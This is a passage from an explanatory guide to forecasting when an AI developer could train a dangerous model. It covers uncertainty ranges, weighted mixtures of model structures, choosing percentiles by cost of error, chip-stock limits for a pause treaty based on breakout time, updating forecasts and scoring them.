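These results may not carry over fully to forecasts, because the participants read about present or past facts and the unemployment ranges extended at most about 10% either way. In the chip forecast, the 95th percentile time is more than seven times the 5th. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. A forecaster may have to accept some loss of trust, because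 a single date would not show the chance of an early finish.

### Doubt about the model itself

The 90% range covers only uncertainty in the inputs. If the formula is wrong, the true date will fall outside the range more than one time in ten. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) warns that numbers can make an assessment look more accurate than it is.

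The AI Futures Project had a surprise of this kind in 2026. In August, its most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from a METR report on Anthropic. The evidence is rough, since METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Even so, when something given less than a 4% chance seems to happen, the forecaster should suspect that the model is wrong, as well as considering bad luck.

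A report can show this kind of doubt by giving the results of rival models side by side. Lifland and colleagues did this when forecasting the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up. Readers can see how much the dates depend on the method, but have to decide which method to believe.

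The other way is to combine the models using stated weights. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each author chose weights for three forecasting methods. A chip forecaster can do the same by randomly drawing a model structure along with the inputs, using the weights as probabilities. The table combines three structures from the worked simulation using illustrative weights.

| Structure | Weight | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
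|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner starts at once; chips fail at 0.1 a year | 40% | August 2027 | May 2028 | February 2033 |
| Owner may wait; methods improve threefold a year | 40% | August 2027 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Staff need at least two years | 20% | End of 2028 | End of 2028 | October 2031 |
| Mixture | | End of August 2027 | September 2028 | April 2031 |

Averaging the dates in each column would be misleading. It would put the 5th percentile at the end of November 2027, three months later than the mixture does, even though 80% of the weight is on structures in which the owner might finish by August.

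Publishing the weights lets readers who disagree substitute their own. For example, giving the staffing limit a weight of 50% and splitting the rest equally would put the median at the end of 2028 and move the 5th percentile by only about three weeks. A moving bar does not belong in the mixture, because it changes the question being forecast.

### Which percentile to use

The median is a reasonable guide for a laboratory planning its budget. If the laboratory has promised customers a delivery date, the 75th percentile, March 2029, would be safer. A government preparing for a rival's model needs the early end of the range.

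The right percentile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose each day of being unprepared after the model arrives costs a, and each day of being ready too soon costs b. The total expected cost is lowest if the government is ready by the date at which the probability of arrival reaches

**b / (a + b)**

If preparing too early and being unprepared are equally bad, the government should be ready by the median date, May 2028. If being unprepared is 19 times as bad, it should be ready by the 5th percentile, August 2027.

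People who disagree about the median may agree about the early dates. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three authors' 10th percentiles for automated coding all fall between January and June 2027, but their medians range from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90th percentiles from April 2030 to October 2070. These dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

### Limits based on breakout time

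A September 2026 proposal for pausing frontier AI would apply this reasoning to a treaty. It would limit chips and permitted models so that a well-resourced group that broke the agreement would need a minimum time to build a dangerous system, whereas Scher and colleagues favour fixed FLOP limits. A system counts as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The proposal aims for an estimated time of two to three years so that the true time is at least one year.

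The spread in the worked simulation gives a rough test of that margin. The next table shows, for each median time, how small the stock would have to be and how likely the owner would still be to finish within a year.

| Median time to model | Stock (H100e) | Chance of finishing within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 100,000 | 30% |
| 2 years | 59,000 | 14% |
| 3 years | 36,000 | 5% |
| 5.5 years | 18,000 | 1% |

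An estimate of three years therefore gives reasonable protection, but an estimate of two years fails about one time in seven. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the compute needed for a dangerous system is less certain than the compute used for past models. If the range for the algorithmic adjustment were a factor of 5 instead of 2, the chance of finishing within a year would be 12% for the three-year target and 21% for the two-year one. The proposal's author also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, which would make the actual time more likely to be shorter than the estimate than longer.

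A treaty could set the early percentile directly rather than choose a margin. It might require a 95% chance that breakout takes at least a year. That would permit a stock of about 35,000 H100e with the original ranges, but only about 20,000 with the wider range for the algorithmic adjustment, so the limit would tighten as uncertainty grew.

The proposal would also adjust the limits over time, for instance if somebody published a more efficient training method. A method that made each FLOP 20% more productive would shorten the run by a sixth, so the permitted stock would have to fall by a sixth to restore the original time. A looser limit on chips could be offset by a stricter limit on permitted models, or the reverse, but doubling the chip limit alone would cut the median time from three years to about 1.7.

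The simulation doesn't show whether 5% is an acceptable risk. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

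In the American debate, technical uncertainty allowed opponents of a complete ban to stress the assumptions under which cheating would be easiest, and supporters to stress how hard it would be in practice. Publishing only one breakout time would invite the same argument over hidden assumptions. If forecasters publish the chances for several sizes of stock, as in the table, negotiators can argue openly about how much risk to accept.

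The one-year minimum also has to cover finding the violation and responding to it. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model. If detection took eight months, governments would have four months left to act.

### When to update

Forecasters should revise their forecasts on a regular schedule. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) planned to revise theirs every quarter. They reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, among other reasons because he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. A record like this lets readers check whether new evidence justified the change.

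If the owner receives more chips or obtains a stolen model, the forecast no longer applies and the forecaster has to make a new one straight away. An observation that was very unlikely under the forecast is also a reason to re-examine the forecasting model.

Forecasters can name the most important observations in advance. For example, the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists measurements of AI on longer tasks, studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. For the worked simulation, the variance shares suggest watching for news about the bar first. The table shows how far single observations would move the median. The estimates assume that the forecaster learns each fact before the final run starts, except for the one about January 2028.

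| Observation | New median (originally May 2028) |
|---|---|
| The owner gives its whole stock to the final run | November 2027 |
| The owner's methods need half the expected compute | November 2027 |
| The stock turns out to be 150,000 H100e | January 2028 |
| The owner has not finished by 1 January 2028 | October 2028 |
| The bar turns out to take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | March 2030 |

To get the result for January 2028, the forecaster discards the 30% of draws in which the owner would already have finished and takes the median of the rest, without re-estimating any input. Lifland and colleagues used the same method when they kept only the simulated histories that matched the inferred speed-up. The method is quick, but it can't correct a wrong formula, and it becomes unreliable when few draws remain.

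### Scoring the forecast

To score a percentile, count the days between the forecast date and the actual one. If q is the percentile written as a fraction, the penalty is

**q × days, if the owner finishes after the forecast date**

**(1 − q) × days, if the owner finishes before it**

The penalty for finishing after a forecast date is small at the 5th percentile, where the forecaster expected a later finish, and large at the 95th. If the owner finishes on 1 January 2029, the penalties for the simulation's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 25, 118 and 51, or about 193 in total. A forecaster who gave May 2028 for all three would get a total penalty of about 350. That forecaster would get a lower penalty than the simulation only if the owner finished within about 11 weeks of the predicted date, which has a one-in-five chance in the simulation.

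This penalty cannot be calculated if the owner never finishes. The forecaster can therefore also give the probability of finishing by each of several fixed dates, since whether the owner has finished by a given date always has a yes-or-no answer. The weighted mixture gives a 23% chance of finishing by the end of 2027, 89% by the end of 2029 and 96% by the end of 2031. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The mixture would score 0.02 if the owner finished in mid-2028 and 0.59 if the owner never finished.

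One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 5% chance to something that then happens. Scores become informative over many forecasts, such as forecasts for several owners or several model releases.

The original forecast should include the scoring rules. They should specify the source for judging whether the owner reached the bar, and what happens if a condition fails. For example, if new chips arrive in 2028, the questions about later dates should be cancelled, but the one about the end of 2027 still counts.

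The forecaster should also score the estimates of stock, utilisation, final-run share and run time separately wherever the facts become known. An owner with twice the expected chips and half the expected final-run share would finish on the median date, so scoring only the date would miss both errors.
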